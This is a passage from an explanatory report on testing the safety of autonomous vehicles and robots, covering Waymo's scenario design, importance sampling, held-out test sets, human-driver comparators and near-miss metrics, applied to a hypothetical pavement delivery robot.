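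Waymo then filters the combinations. If the operating domain excludes unprotected left turns, the engineers remove scenarios in which the car makes one. They also remove combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two vehicles that approach from opposite directions and both turn right. They add "salient factors", conditions that could materially affect the car's performance, such as a hidden pedestrian, a steep slope or a low sun.

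Waymo then uses national databases of human drivers' crashes to confirm that its combinations cover all known types of crash. These databases miss some collisions and contain little detail about the moments before impact, so Waymo also uses recordings of crashes and near-crashes from instrumented cars and dashboard cameras. The recordings help engineers set realistic ranges for speed and acceleration.

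For the new cities, Waymo started from the scenarios it had built for suburban Chandler, Arizona. It dropped those with roundabouts, which the new domain did not include, and looked for differences in its driving data. Its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Waymo therefore added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of them involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

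Waymo used road testing to check the set. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on an occasion when a test driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Kusano and colleagues emphasise that the set already covered most of the events. But Waymo missed a quarter of them despite more than ten years of road testing, so a newcomer would probably miss more.

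The delivery robot's makers also lack some of the data available to Waymo. Police crash databases contain little about pavements, where people rarely report a bumped ankle. The makers could film ordinary pavement traffic from a fixed camera, and ask wheelchair users and couriers about near misses. These sources would not be as good as a national crash database, but they would be better than guessing.

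### Scenario families for robots among pedestrians

Researchers in social navigation, the study of how robots should move among people, have already listed many common encounters. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) groups them into hallway, doorway, interpersonal, crowd and specialised scenarios. It also proposes a "scenario card" for each encounter. The card for a frontal approach specifies a space wide enough for the robot and a person to pass each other, with the two starting at opposite ends. It lists success and quality measures, and defines failure as hitting the person or running out of time.

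The delivery robot's makers can take these families as a starting point and add what the pavement brings:

| Family | Typical benchmark version | Additions for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal approach | A person and a robot meet head-on | A double pushchair on a narrow footway |
| Overtaking | One passes the other from behind | A runner, or a child on a scooter |
| Blind corner | They meet where neither can see the other | A parked van, or a shop doorway |
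| Doorway | One waits while the other comes through | Passengers getting off a bus |
| Crowd | The robot moves along with or across a flow of people | A school gate at home time |
| Disturbance | A person chases or blocks the robot | Several children, or a dog |

A scenario family has to be specific enough for testers to recognise and loose enough to allow for what people actually do. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against prescribing behaviour so narrowly that natural variations are excluded. Repeatable experiments need a tighter script. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) defines five scenarios and stages each in two places. In the frontal approach scenario, the participant starts walking when the robot reaches a set point, and knows that the robot is supposed to give way. This makes policies easier to compare, but a participant who knows the script is unlikely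 to be startled.

Many simulated pedestrians are also unusually well behaved. In seven of the eight scenarios in *RESONATE* (2026), people walk at 0.4 to 1 metre per second, slower than the delivery robot's top speed. They treat the robot as another person and change course only to avoid a collision. In the eighth, which may be the most relevant to the first week of a public pilot, a curious person chases the robot and gets in its way.

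Simulated people can also look too much alike. The simulator *NavIsaacLab* (2026) lists customisable clothing and body types as future work. A simulator without models of children cannot show whether the robot would detect a child.

Difficulty ratings also need careful interpretation. *SONG* (2026) grades its 500 simulated episodes by route length, number of sharp turns, encounters with people and corridor width. For each factor, it divides the episodes into three groups of equal size and gives them 0, 1 or 2 points. "Hard" therefore means harder than the other episodes in the set, and a set of easy episodes would still have a hard third. *SONG* also places each start and goal so that the robot is certain to meet pedestrians. This makes the test efficient, but a robot that fails 10% of the episodes would not necessarily fail on 10% of its trips.

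### Choosing which cases to run

Waymo uses segmentation, dividing the possible situations into groups and choosing representative cases from each. For a car pulling out of a driveway, Waymo's engineers vary the parked vehicles that block the view, but not whether the road has three lanes or five, which probably makes no difference. Waymo can then run the same fixed set of cases on every release and compare one release with the next.

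Random sampling instead draws cases as often as they would occur in service. It gives a direct estimate of the real failure rate, but most of its runs cover uneventful encounters.

Dividing test runs equally among segments can find more faults than random sampling or fewer, depending on how common the faulty segments are in real use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) analyses a policy with a single fault in one segment. If testers divide their runs equally among 100 segments, the faulty one gets 1% of them. That is ten times as many as random sampling would give it if the segment makes up 0.1% of real encounters, but only a twentieth as many if it makes up 20%.

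A segmented test can also provide an estimate of the real failure rate, but only if the testers know how common each segment is. They multiply each segment's failure rate by its share of real encounters and add up the results. Here is an invented example for the delivery robot, where a failure is any contact with a person:

| Segment | Share of encounters | Failure rate in tests | Contribution to the overall rate |
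|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking in the open | 95% | 0.01% | 0.0095% |
| Adult stepping out from behind a van | 4% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Child running after a ball | 1% | 4% | 0.04% |

The overall rate is about 0.07%, or 7 contacts in 10,000 encounters. A simple average of the three failure rates would be 1.5%, more than twenty times the overall rate. Waymo's scenarios have no such weights, and Kusano and colleagues say their goal is not to estimate an overall crash rate.

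### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate the real failure rate. Let f(x) be the probability of meeting concrete scenario x in service. Let I(x) be 1 if the robot fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The real failure rate p is the sum over all scenarios:

p = Σ I(x) × f(x)

The testers choose scenarios with different probabilities, g(x), that favour the dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

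p = Σ I(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × g(x)

This is the average value of I(x) × f(x)/g(x) when the scenarios come from g. After n runs, the testers can therefore estimate the failure rate by adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by n:

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × w(xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x)/g(x)

If the testers ran a scenario 500 times as often as it occurs in service, each failure in it counts for 1/500.

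Suppose the pedestrian is a running child in 1 of every 1,000 parked-van encounters and a walking adult in the rest. The robot hits the child in 10% of those cases and never hits the adult, so the true contact rate is 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 random simulated runs, the testers would expect only one contact and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If they use the child in half the runs instead, they can expect about 500 contacts. The raw contact rate is then 5%, 500 times the true rate. Weighting each contact by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 corrects the estimate to 500 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would need about five million runs to be as precise.

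The correction is only as accurate as f. If children run out twice as often as the testers believe, the true contact rate is twice the estimate. For a pavement, someone has to measure f by counting how often this happens on site.

Rare failures in undersampled cases can also distort the result. In the example, each adult run has a weight of about 2, so a single contact with an adult would triple the estimate. Testers can limit this distortion by drawing a fixed share of the runs from ordinary service conditions. If that share is 20%, no weight can exceed 5. If the testers never include wheelchair users, weighting cannot correct for the omission.

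### Searching for failures

Adaptive failure search uses earlier results to choose the next test case. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) applies this to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, by searching first for conflicts and then for collisions. Another approach, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequences of events that end in failure.

The search can find only failures within its starting ranges. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) draws on 143 recorded crashes and concentrates on rear-end collisions, the most common type. It builds its logical scenario from the most common value of each element, which gives clear weather and daylight. A search within that scenario would never find a failure caused by a low sun.

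*ROBOGATE* combines a broad survey with a focused search. It simulates robot arms picking up and placing objects, and varies up to eight parameters, including the object's weight and how slippery it is. The first stage spread 20,000 runs across the parameter ranges, half with a Franka Panda arm and half with a UR5e. The second stage ran the Franka arm another 10,000 times in the ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Testers learn more from these cases than from those in which the robot nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

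The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of its runs in the first stage and 63.9% in the second, or 48.6% overall. The increase came only from a change in the choice of cases, since both stages used the same scripted controller rather than a learned policy. None of these figures is the success rate to expect in a factory, because that depends on which objects the factory handles. Success ranged from below 10% with the most slippery objects to above 70% with the least slippery.

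The focused stage was less efficient than planned. Only 31.1% of its coverage fell in the boundary zone, whereas *ROBOGATE* predicted about 40% from spreading the runs evenly within the narrowed ranges. The extra runs still helped a statistical model predict failures. Its score rose from 0.754 to 0.780, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although some of that gain may reflect the different mix of cases.

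*ROBOGATE* also gives an equation for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time. For a 0.1 kg object, the required friction coefficient is 0.43. For a 1 kg object, the text gives 0.62, but the equation gives 0.82. Anyone using the equation to set an operating limit should first check it against the data.

A failure rate from an adversarial search is an even poorer guide to the failure rate in service, because the search targets cases where the robot fails. If it finds 200 collisions in 1,000 runs, the robot might still collide only once in a million encounters in service. Reweighting could correct this if the testers knew the probability of the search picking each case, but that depends on all the earlier results and is often unknown. Testers can instead use the search to find the dangerous regions, then draw a fresh sample from a known distribution that favours those regions,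 and reweight the results.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make the robot much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults might prevent fewer failures than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. But a fleet of 5,000 robots would run into each such rare fault about once a year, so the makers should still fix those that could kill someone.

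### Situations nobody listed

Developers often report coverage, the share of listed situations that they have tested. Zhao and colleagues point out that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage does not measure how often the robot would fail in service. The percentage also depends on how the developers divided up the list. A team that counts "rain" as one condition will reach full coverage sooner than one that separates drizzle from a downpour.

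*ROBOGATE* shows how much the choice of scenarios affects the measured success rate. A scripted controller on the Franka arm succeeded every time on a fixed suite of 68 scenarios. In 10,000 runs spread across the parameter ranges, the arm succeeded a third of the time.

Developers cannot test situations they have not imagined, but they can estimate how often such situations arise by logging every conflict during supervised street trials and checking whether it fits a family on the list. If 300 conflicts in a row fit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of unlisted conflicts, provided the conflicts are independent and the streets stay the same. At 1,000 trips a week with two conflicts per trip, that could still mean 20 unlisted conflicts a week. The bound does not measure how dangerous they would be.

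The makers can also give the robot a response that doesn't depend on recognising the situation. For example, a delivery robot that stops for any solid object doesn't need to identify a harp. This approach suits most of the pavement, but it is less suitable at a crossing, where a stopped robot may itself be a hazard.

Even a good list loses value once developers start tuning the robot to pass it. According to *ROBOGATE*, the robot-arm policies that collapsed on *LIBERO-PRO*'s varied tasks had memorised movements and layouts. *ROBOGATE* also trained a policy called GR00T N1.6 on data from part of the original benchmark. The policy succeeded in 97.65% of the benchmark's tests but in none of *ROBOGATE*'s 68 scenarios. Memorisation may not be the only cause, because the second test also used a different simulator.

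Developers therefore need a held-out set, a group of scenarios they never use for training or tuning. Holding out whole families is safer than holding out individual concrete scenarios. If developers tune on a scenario in which a child runs out at 2 metres per second, a held-out scenario with the child running at 2.1 metres per second tests almost nothing new.

Scores on a held-out set become less reliable the more often developers use it, even if they see only the scores. Suppose they try 20 versions of the policy on 100 held-out scenarios, and every version has a true success rate of 90%. The best score will typically be about 95%, by luck. If they release that version and report its score, they will overstate its success rate. Someone outside the development team should keep the set, limit how often the team can use it, and test the version the team chooses on a fresh sample of scenarios.

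This conflicts with the need to compare releases on the same scenarios. Waymo can use its fixed set to check software changes during development, but scenarios used this way are no longer held out. A mixed test can serve both purposes. *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (2026), which presents a simulator for social navigation, gives the example of a hospital care robot that repeats one fixed scenario five times and then completes 25 random tasks. The delivery robot's makers could similarly keep a fixed set for comparing releases and add new held-out scenarios from each month of street trials. Once the developers have studied why the robot failed a held-out scenario, they would move it to the fixed set and write a replacement.

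## Choosing what the robot is compared with

Suppose the delivery robot touches the pedestrian in 12 of 500 simulated parked-van scenarios. That is a very good result if an attentive person pushing a trolley of the same weight would have made contact in 60. But an engineer could write a basic program in an afternoon that brakes for anything within two metres, and if that program would have made contact in only three, the learned policy is worse. The makers should choose the comparator before they see the score, because with several to pick from they could usually find one that the robot beats.

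| Comparator | What it can help to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model of an attentive human | Could a good driver have avoided this collision? | How often such collisions happen in service |
| Average human record | Does the robot crash less than the people doing the job now? | Whether it beats a sober, careful person |
| Simple hand-written controller | Does the learning add anything? | Whether either one is safe enough |
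| Previous release | Did the latest change make the robot worse? | Whether the previous release was any good |
| Teleoperated robot | Does the policy or the machine's body limit performance? | How safe the robot is on its own |
| No robot at all | Does the service add harm overall? | Which fault to fix |

### A driver who never looks away

The attentive driver in Waymo's collision-avoidance tests is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it begins. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver performs like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something.

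The model's response time depends on how fast the conflict develops. Engineers measure the ramp-up time, which runs from the start of the surprising event until, roughly, the danger has become obvious. The response time is a linear function of it:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

A child who bolts from behind a van is obviously in danger almost at once. A car that drifts slowly over a lane line might look harmless for a second or two, so an attentive driver takes longer to react. With an invented intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.5, the driver would respond after 0.7 seconds to a ramp-up of 0.4 seconds, and after 1.5 seconds to a ramp-up of 2 seconds.

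Lowering the intercept makes the comparator stricter, much like choosing a faster percentile of the population. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, because of the potential for severe injury. At 30 miles per hour, responding 0.2 seconds sooner gives the model driver nearly three more metres to brake.

Waymo then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever reaction turns out best. This gives the model an advantage over even a very alert person, who has to choose before knowing the outcome.

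To pass, the car must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious-injury events. It must do so within each group of related scenarios, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts. The car may do worse than the model in individual scenarios, but good results at junctions can't make up for poor results with cyclists.

Kusano and colleagues support the choice of model with a reconstruction of real fatal crashes. When NIEON took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising move, it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk, which makes it a demanding comparator. But the sample contains only crashes that the original drivers failed to avoid, and even an ordinary driver would probably avoid some of them on a second attempt. The result therefore doesn't mean that attentive driving would prevent 84% of serious injuries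 on the road.

### Whether the scenarios can tell drivers apart

A car could match NIEON simply because the scenarios were so easy that anyone would have passed, or so hard that nobody could. Waymo therefore tests the scenarios before relying on them. It makes the model driver faster or slower by fixed steps, runs each version through the scenarios, and checks whether the collision rates differ by more than chance would explain. The check is a single-proportion z-test:

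z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p₀ is the standard driver's collision rate, p is the slower driver's rate and n is the number of scenarios. If the two drivers were equally good, z would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose the standard driver collides in 20% of the scenarios and the slower one in 26%. With 50 scenarios, z is 1.06, which is too low to distinguish the two reliably. With 200 scenarios of the same kind, z rises to 2.12, which is high enough. If the 150 added scenarios were ones that both drivers pass easily, z would stay at about 1. When a group of scenarios fails the test, Waymo adds more scenarios to it, but avoids adding many in which a collision is trivial to avoid or unavoidable for the model.

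This check doesn't depend on the car's own results, so developers can't use it to select scenarios that their car happens to win. But it varies only the response time, and scenarios that separate quick drivers from slow ones may not show whether a robot recognises wheelchairs. The delivery robot's makers could also deliberately degrade the robot, for example by blurring its camera, and see whether its score falls.

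### Which collisions a skilled driver could prevent

Regulators use a similar comparator but describe it in words. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, and a related EU regulation. Both regulations treat risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", but neither defines risk or safety.

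Someone still has to turn "careful" and "competent" into numbers. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines "careful" as noticing a risk in time and "competent" as being skilled in an emergency. A reference driver who is too cautious would lead to a car that makes very little progress, while one who is too unskilled would let a dangerous car pass the assessment. UN Regulation 157 includes two driver models, one of them based on emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. Both models avoid collisions by braking and never swerve.

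The regulation also forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", again without giving numbers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) proposes a way to calculate both foreseeability and preventability. It uses data from 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers, in which the vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times.

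They count a scenario as foreseeable if its values lie within a range that drivers go outside less often than a chosen rate, such as once in 100 hours. The result depends heavily on how they estimate the extremes. At that rate, one method puts the limit for the leading vehicle's average braking at 5.41 m/s² and another at 3.36 m/s². Their own model driver can brake at 6 m/s², so under the lower limit, some stops that an ordinary driver could easily make would count as unforeseeable.

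Repeatedly simulating the model driver in the same concrete scenario tests whether a collision was preventable. The driver's reaction time varies from run to run, with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds, so only some runs may end in a collision. The share that do is an estimate of the collision probability. If this probability is above a threshold, such as 50%, the collision counts as one that a skilled driver could not reasonably have prevented.

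Checking only which side of the threshold the collision probability lies on saves a lot of computing. If the true probability were 50%, seven collisions in a row would happen only 0.5^7 = 0.8% of the time, so seven identical outcomes are enough when the accepted chance of error is 1%. Cases closer to the threshold need more runs, up to a limit of 100.

The threshold is a value judgement. At 50%, the robot would be excused for a collision that a skilled driver avoids almost half the time, which seems too lenient if the robot hits a child on a pavement.

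Newer models are designed to reproduce more of what people do. Earlier models usually cover one type of conflict or one aspect of the response, such as its timing, according to *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). The model in that paper covers timing, choice of manoeuvre and execution together. Its simulated driver judges another car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how fast that apparent size grows. It assumes that others will follow the rules of the road until they visibly break them. As events depart from what it expected, evidence builds up that its current plan is no longer suitable, and when there is enough, it makes a new one. It can consider only a limited number of plans, and needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

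Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human data on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car fails to give way at a junction, and it closely reproduced the behaviour of people in driving simulators. The modelled driver has to commit to a manoeuvre under pressure, whereas NIEON is given the best of three manoeuvres. But a model that reproduces human behaviour also reproduces human collisions, so a developer using it for comparison would still have to decide how good the driver ought to be.

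### The average human record

Driver models can't provide a per-mile crash rate for the road because, as Waymo explains, nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive. Waymo compares its record in service with that of all human drivers in the areas where it operates.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison covers surface streets and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

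| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The bottom row amounts to about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is a small count, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the upper end, Waymo's rate would be about 85% below the human one. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for a human benchmark that is too high or too low.

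**Road mix** can change the benchmark a great deal. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 90% below the local benchmark, but would be only 66% below the Phoenix one. Within each city, Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

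Under-reporting, by contrast, makes human drivers look safer than they are. Driverless-car companies have to report even minor injuries to the US government, whereas about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is based on a national estimate and may not suit every city. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

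The crash rates for the robot and for human drivers also have to count the same thing. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair benchmark is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look over 70% worse than them.

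A company that publishes its own safety record has an interest in the result, so a check by outsiders is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did such a check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. They removed minor crashes from the driverless cars' record instead of adding unreported crashes to the human drivers' record. To decide which to remove, they read every incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or company name on its doors.

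From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Estimates for particular types of victim are much less precise. Three crashes involved cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger and more recent data set shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

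Both analyses find lower crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers, but their human benchmarks differ widely in some places. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since they averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use most. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo, 0.31 per million miles, which is still 76% below their human rate. Comparing Waymo's rate from one analysis with the human rate from the other could therefore be misleading.

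Neither analysis settles the question of deaths. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison, although its total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure is for a single version of the software with no deaths, whereas Waymo's total combines miles driven on many releases.

Beating the average is also a lower standard than beating a careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. One partial check is to compare Waymo with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. An insurance study that Waymo cites covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars.

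### The previous release, and no robot at all

Human benchmarks change slowly, but developers may release new software every few weeks. Comparing each version with the last is a quick way to find out whether a change has made the robot worse. Before its launch in San Francisco, Waymo found that a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian scenarios. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The new behaviour also changed when the NIEON model driver began to react, and the release had only one additional collision when measured against NIEON. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and left it unchanged.

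That may well have been right, but Waymo came up with the "more cautious" explanation after seeing the result. The decision is easier to defend because the release still met the criterion set beforehand. Without a fixed criterion, small losses can accumulate. If a developer tolerates a 2% higher collision rate in each release, the rate after the tenth update will be 22% above the original.

Whether the service reduces crashes compared with having no robot at all depends on what it replaces. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, a driverless mile reduces injury crashes if it replaces more than 0.18 miles of human driving. A trip that someone would otherwise have made on foot replaces none. A taxi service probably meets this threshold easily, even counting the miles its cars drive empty. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause more crashes overall, but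 that isn't quite the right test because it doesn't measure how much human driving each driverless mile replaces.

The delivery robot's makers would have to find out how parcels reach the district now. If the robot replaces a van, they can count the crashes the van would have had as avoided. If it mainly carries extra orders, there may be no avoided crashes to offset the risk it adds. Adding up the harm can also obscure who bears it. Replacing vans could make the road safer for cyclists but the pavement more dangerous for blind pedestrians.

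### Robots with no human equivalent

The delivery robot's makers would have to collect their own human benchmark by following couriers with trolleys, and they may need more data than they expect. Suppose the robot makes 3 contacts in 1,000 trips and the couriers make 10 in 1,000. If the couriers' rate were based on a million trips, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With only 1,000 courier trips, the difference would fall just short of significance, because the couriers' rate is uncertain too. About 3,000 courier trips at the same rate would be enough.

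Comparing a humanoid with a person doing the same chore is the obvious choice but can be unhelpfully harsh. If a robot takes twenty minutes to hang up a shirt, the cause might be a poor policy or poor hands. Having a person operate the same robot remotely helps to show which. In AutoRT, remote operators succeeded far more often than the learned policy, although on different tasks, which suggests that the robots' bodies were not the main obstacle. A remote operator's performance isn't a strict upper limit, however, because video delay and a narrow view can make a person slower than a good policy.

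Comparing a humanoid with a person also misses some of the humanoid's risks. For example, a humanoid could fall on a small child when its battery runs out. For that hazard, a wheeled robot that does the same chores or a home with no robot would be a more informative comparison.

### How a weak baseline flatters a robot

Researchers often compare a new policy with simpler or older methods, called baselines. In social navigation, common baselines include hand-written controllers such as the social force model, which steers as if people repelled one another, and ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), which assumes that two parties on a collision course will each do half of the avoiding.

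ORCA assumes that the robot and a pedestrian will each make half of the correction needed to avoid a collision. If the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, that assumption is false. ORCA keeps recalculating, but each time it leaves half of the remaining correction to a pedestrian who will never make it, and at close range that can cause a collision. A policy trained among the same pedestrians learns to do all the avoiding itself, so it may beat ORCA by a wide margin partly because the test violates ORCA's assumption. A fairer baseline would be a version of ORCA that takes full responsibility for avoiding people.

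Pedestrians who are too helpful cause the opposite problem. In most of *RESONATE*'s scenarios, people change course to avoid a collision. A useful baseline is a robot that drives straight to its goal and ignores everyone. If it rarely touches anyone, the simulated people are preventing most of the collisions, and a learned policy's low contact rate is little evidence of skill. A second crude baseline is a robot that never moves. It could have few contacts while delivering nothing, so the makers also have to count completed deliveries.

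Manipulation researchers usually compare a new policy with other learned policies, often ones trained on the same demonstrations. This can show which training method works better, but it is little help in deciding whether a factory should use any of them. On *ROBOGATE*'s fixed suite, where the script never failed and GR00T N1.6 never succeeded, a new policy with a 10% success rate would be a great improvement on GR00T but still far worse than the script. Scripts can also have unfair advantages, for example if the simulator gives them an object's exact position while the learned policy has to find the object with a camera.

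Even a well-chosen baseline can score lower than it should if developers put less effort into it than into their own policy. They may spend months adjusting their policy and then run the baseline once with its default settings. If they also report the best score from many versions of their policy, luck will inflate that score, an advantage the baseline doesn't get from a single attempt. The delivery robot's makers can avoid this by tuning the hand-written controller about as much as their own policy, ideally with an engineer who wants the controller to win, and by testing the final version of each on new scenarios.

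## Choosing metrics and setting thresholds before the tests

As well as choosing a comparator, a robot's makers have to decide before the first test what to count and how much of it is too much. A delivery robot might touch fewer people than a courier with a trolley but force more people off the kerb, and the makers would have to decide which of these matters.

### What to count

| Kind of metric | How to compute it | How well it predicts harm | How to score well without being safer |
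|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Contacts per 1,000 encounters, and the likely injury from each | Directly, but serious cases are rare | Leave out contacts that seem to be the other person's fault |
| Near misses | Shortest time to collision, or smallest clearance, in each encounter | Fairly well for ranking encounters, poorly for injury rates | Brake so hard that people behind run into the robot |
| Rule-keeping | Breaches per 100 km, such as crossing on red | Depends on the rule | Obey the signal but wait across the dropped kerb |
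| Interventions | Takeovers per 100 trips | Poorly, because supervisors differ | Tell supervisors to wait longer |
| Task success | Share of deliveries completed | Hardly at all | Push through crowds to arrive on time |
| Burden on bystanders | Seconds of delay, people who step into the road | Well for steps into the road, poorly for delay | Report only the average delay |

Even contacts are hard to count. Waymo's collision count leaves out impacts that involve only the rear of its car and impacts that happen while the car is stationary. Kusano and colleagues say this does not affect the result, because the model driver would have had the same collisions. On a pavement, leaving out collisions with a stationary robot would hide an important hazard, because a blind pedestrian can fall over it.

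Pass criteria based on traffic rules need some flexibility. In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) propose that a vehicle must obey traffic rules whenever other road users behave reasonably. If someone else behaves unreasonably, a breach gets a severity score instead of an automatic fail. The delivery robot could then swerve into a cycle lane to avoid a child who has fallen over without automatically failing the test. German law is less clear. Read literally, it could mean that a vehicle loses its permit after a single breach, according to Nolte and colleagues, whereas the UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires only an "acceptably low risk" of an infraction.

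Takeover rates are a poor measure of safety, for the reasons given earlier. A better metric is the number of takeovers that end in a contact when the makers simulate the same situation without the supervisor stepping in.

The UK act treats inconvenience to the public, such as delay to bystanders, as something to limit alongside injury. Average delay can hide the worst cases. If 99 people lose one second each and a wheelchair user has to turn back and loses five minutes, the average is about four seconds.

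### Measuring near misses

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so even a short trial can measure them. The most widely used measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If the delivery robot and a pedestrian are 6 metres apart and approach each other at 1.5 metres per second each, the gap closes at 3 metres per second and the time to collision is 2 seconds. German rules require automated vehicles to keep this time above 3 seconds at junctions or carry out a systematic safety evaluation. At these speeds on a pavement, the robot would breach a 3-second limit whenever it came within 9 metres of someone walking towards it, which happens in almost every encounter. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of near-miss measures, warns that suitable limits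 depend heavily on who or what the testers are assessing.

Time to collision also leaves out anyone who is not on a collision course, as *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. A robot could pass 5 cm from a toddler's hand at full speed without ever having a time to collision, so the makers also need to measure clearance.

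Two other measures cover further cases. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a runner crosses the robot's path and the robot reaches the same paving stone 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. The other measure is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. For a robot approaching someone who is standing still, it is:

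required deceleration = speed² / (2 × gap)

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person half a metre away must brake at 2.25 m/s² or more to stop before reaching them. If it can brake at only 2 m/s² on wet paving, it will hit the person unless it swerves or the person moves.

The duration of a close encounter also matters. A robot that follows close behind someone for a minute can have the same minimum time to collision as one that comes that close for an instant. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for traffic data, therefore includes a measure of how long a road user stays below a chosen limit.

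Near misses are only loosely related to injuries. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) find no consensus on how dangerous a time to collision between 1 and 2.5 seconds is, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The correlation between near misses and crashes varies with the setting and the chosen threshold. They consider such measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for calculating absolute risk. Myers and Saigol are more hopeful. They cite a common workplace safety principle that minor accidents rise and fall with major ones, and suggest counting how often safety margins are lost where serious outcomes are too rare to measure.

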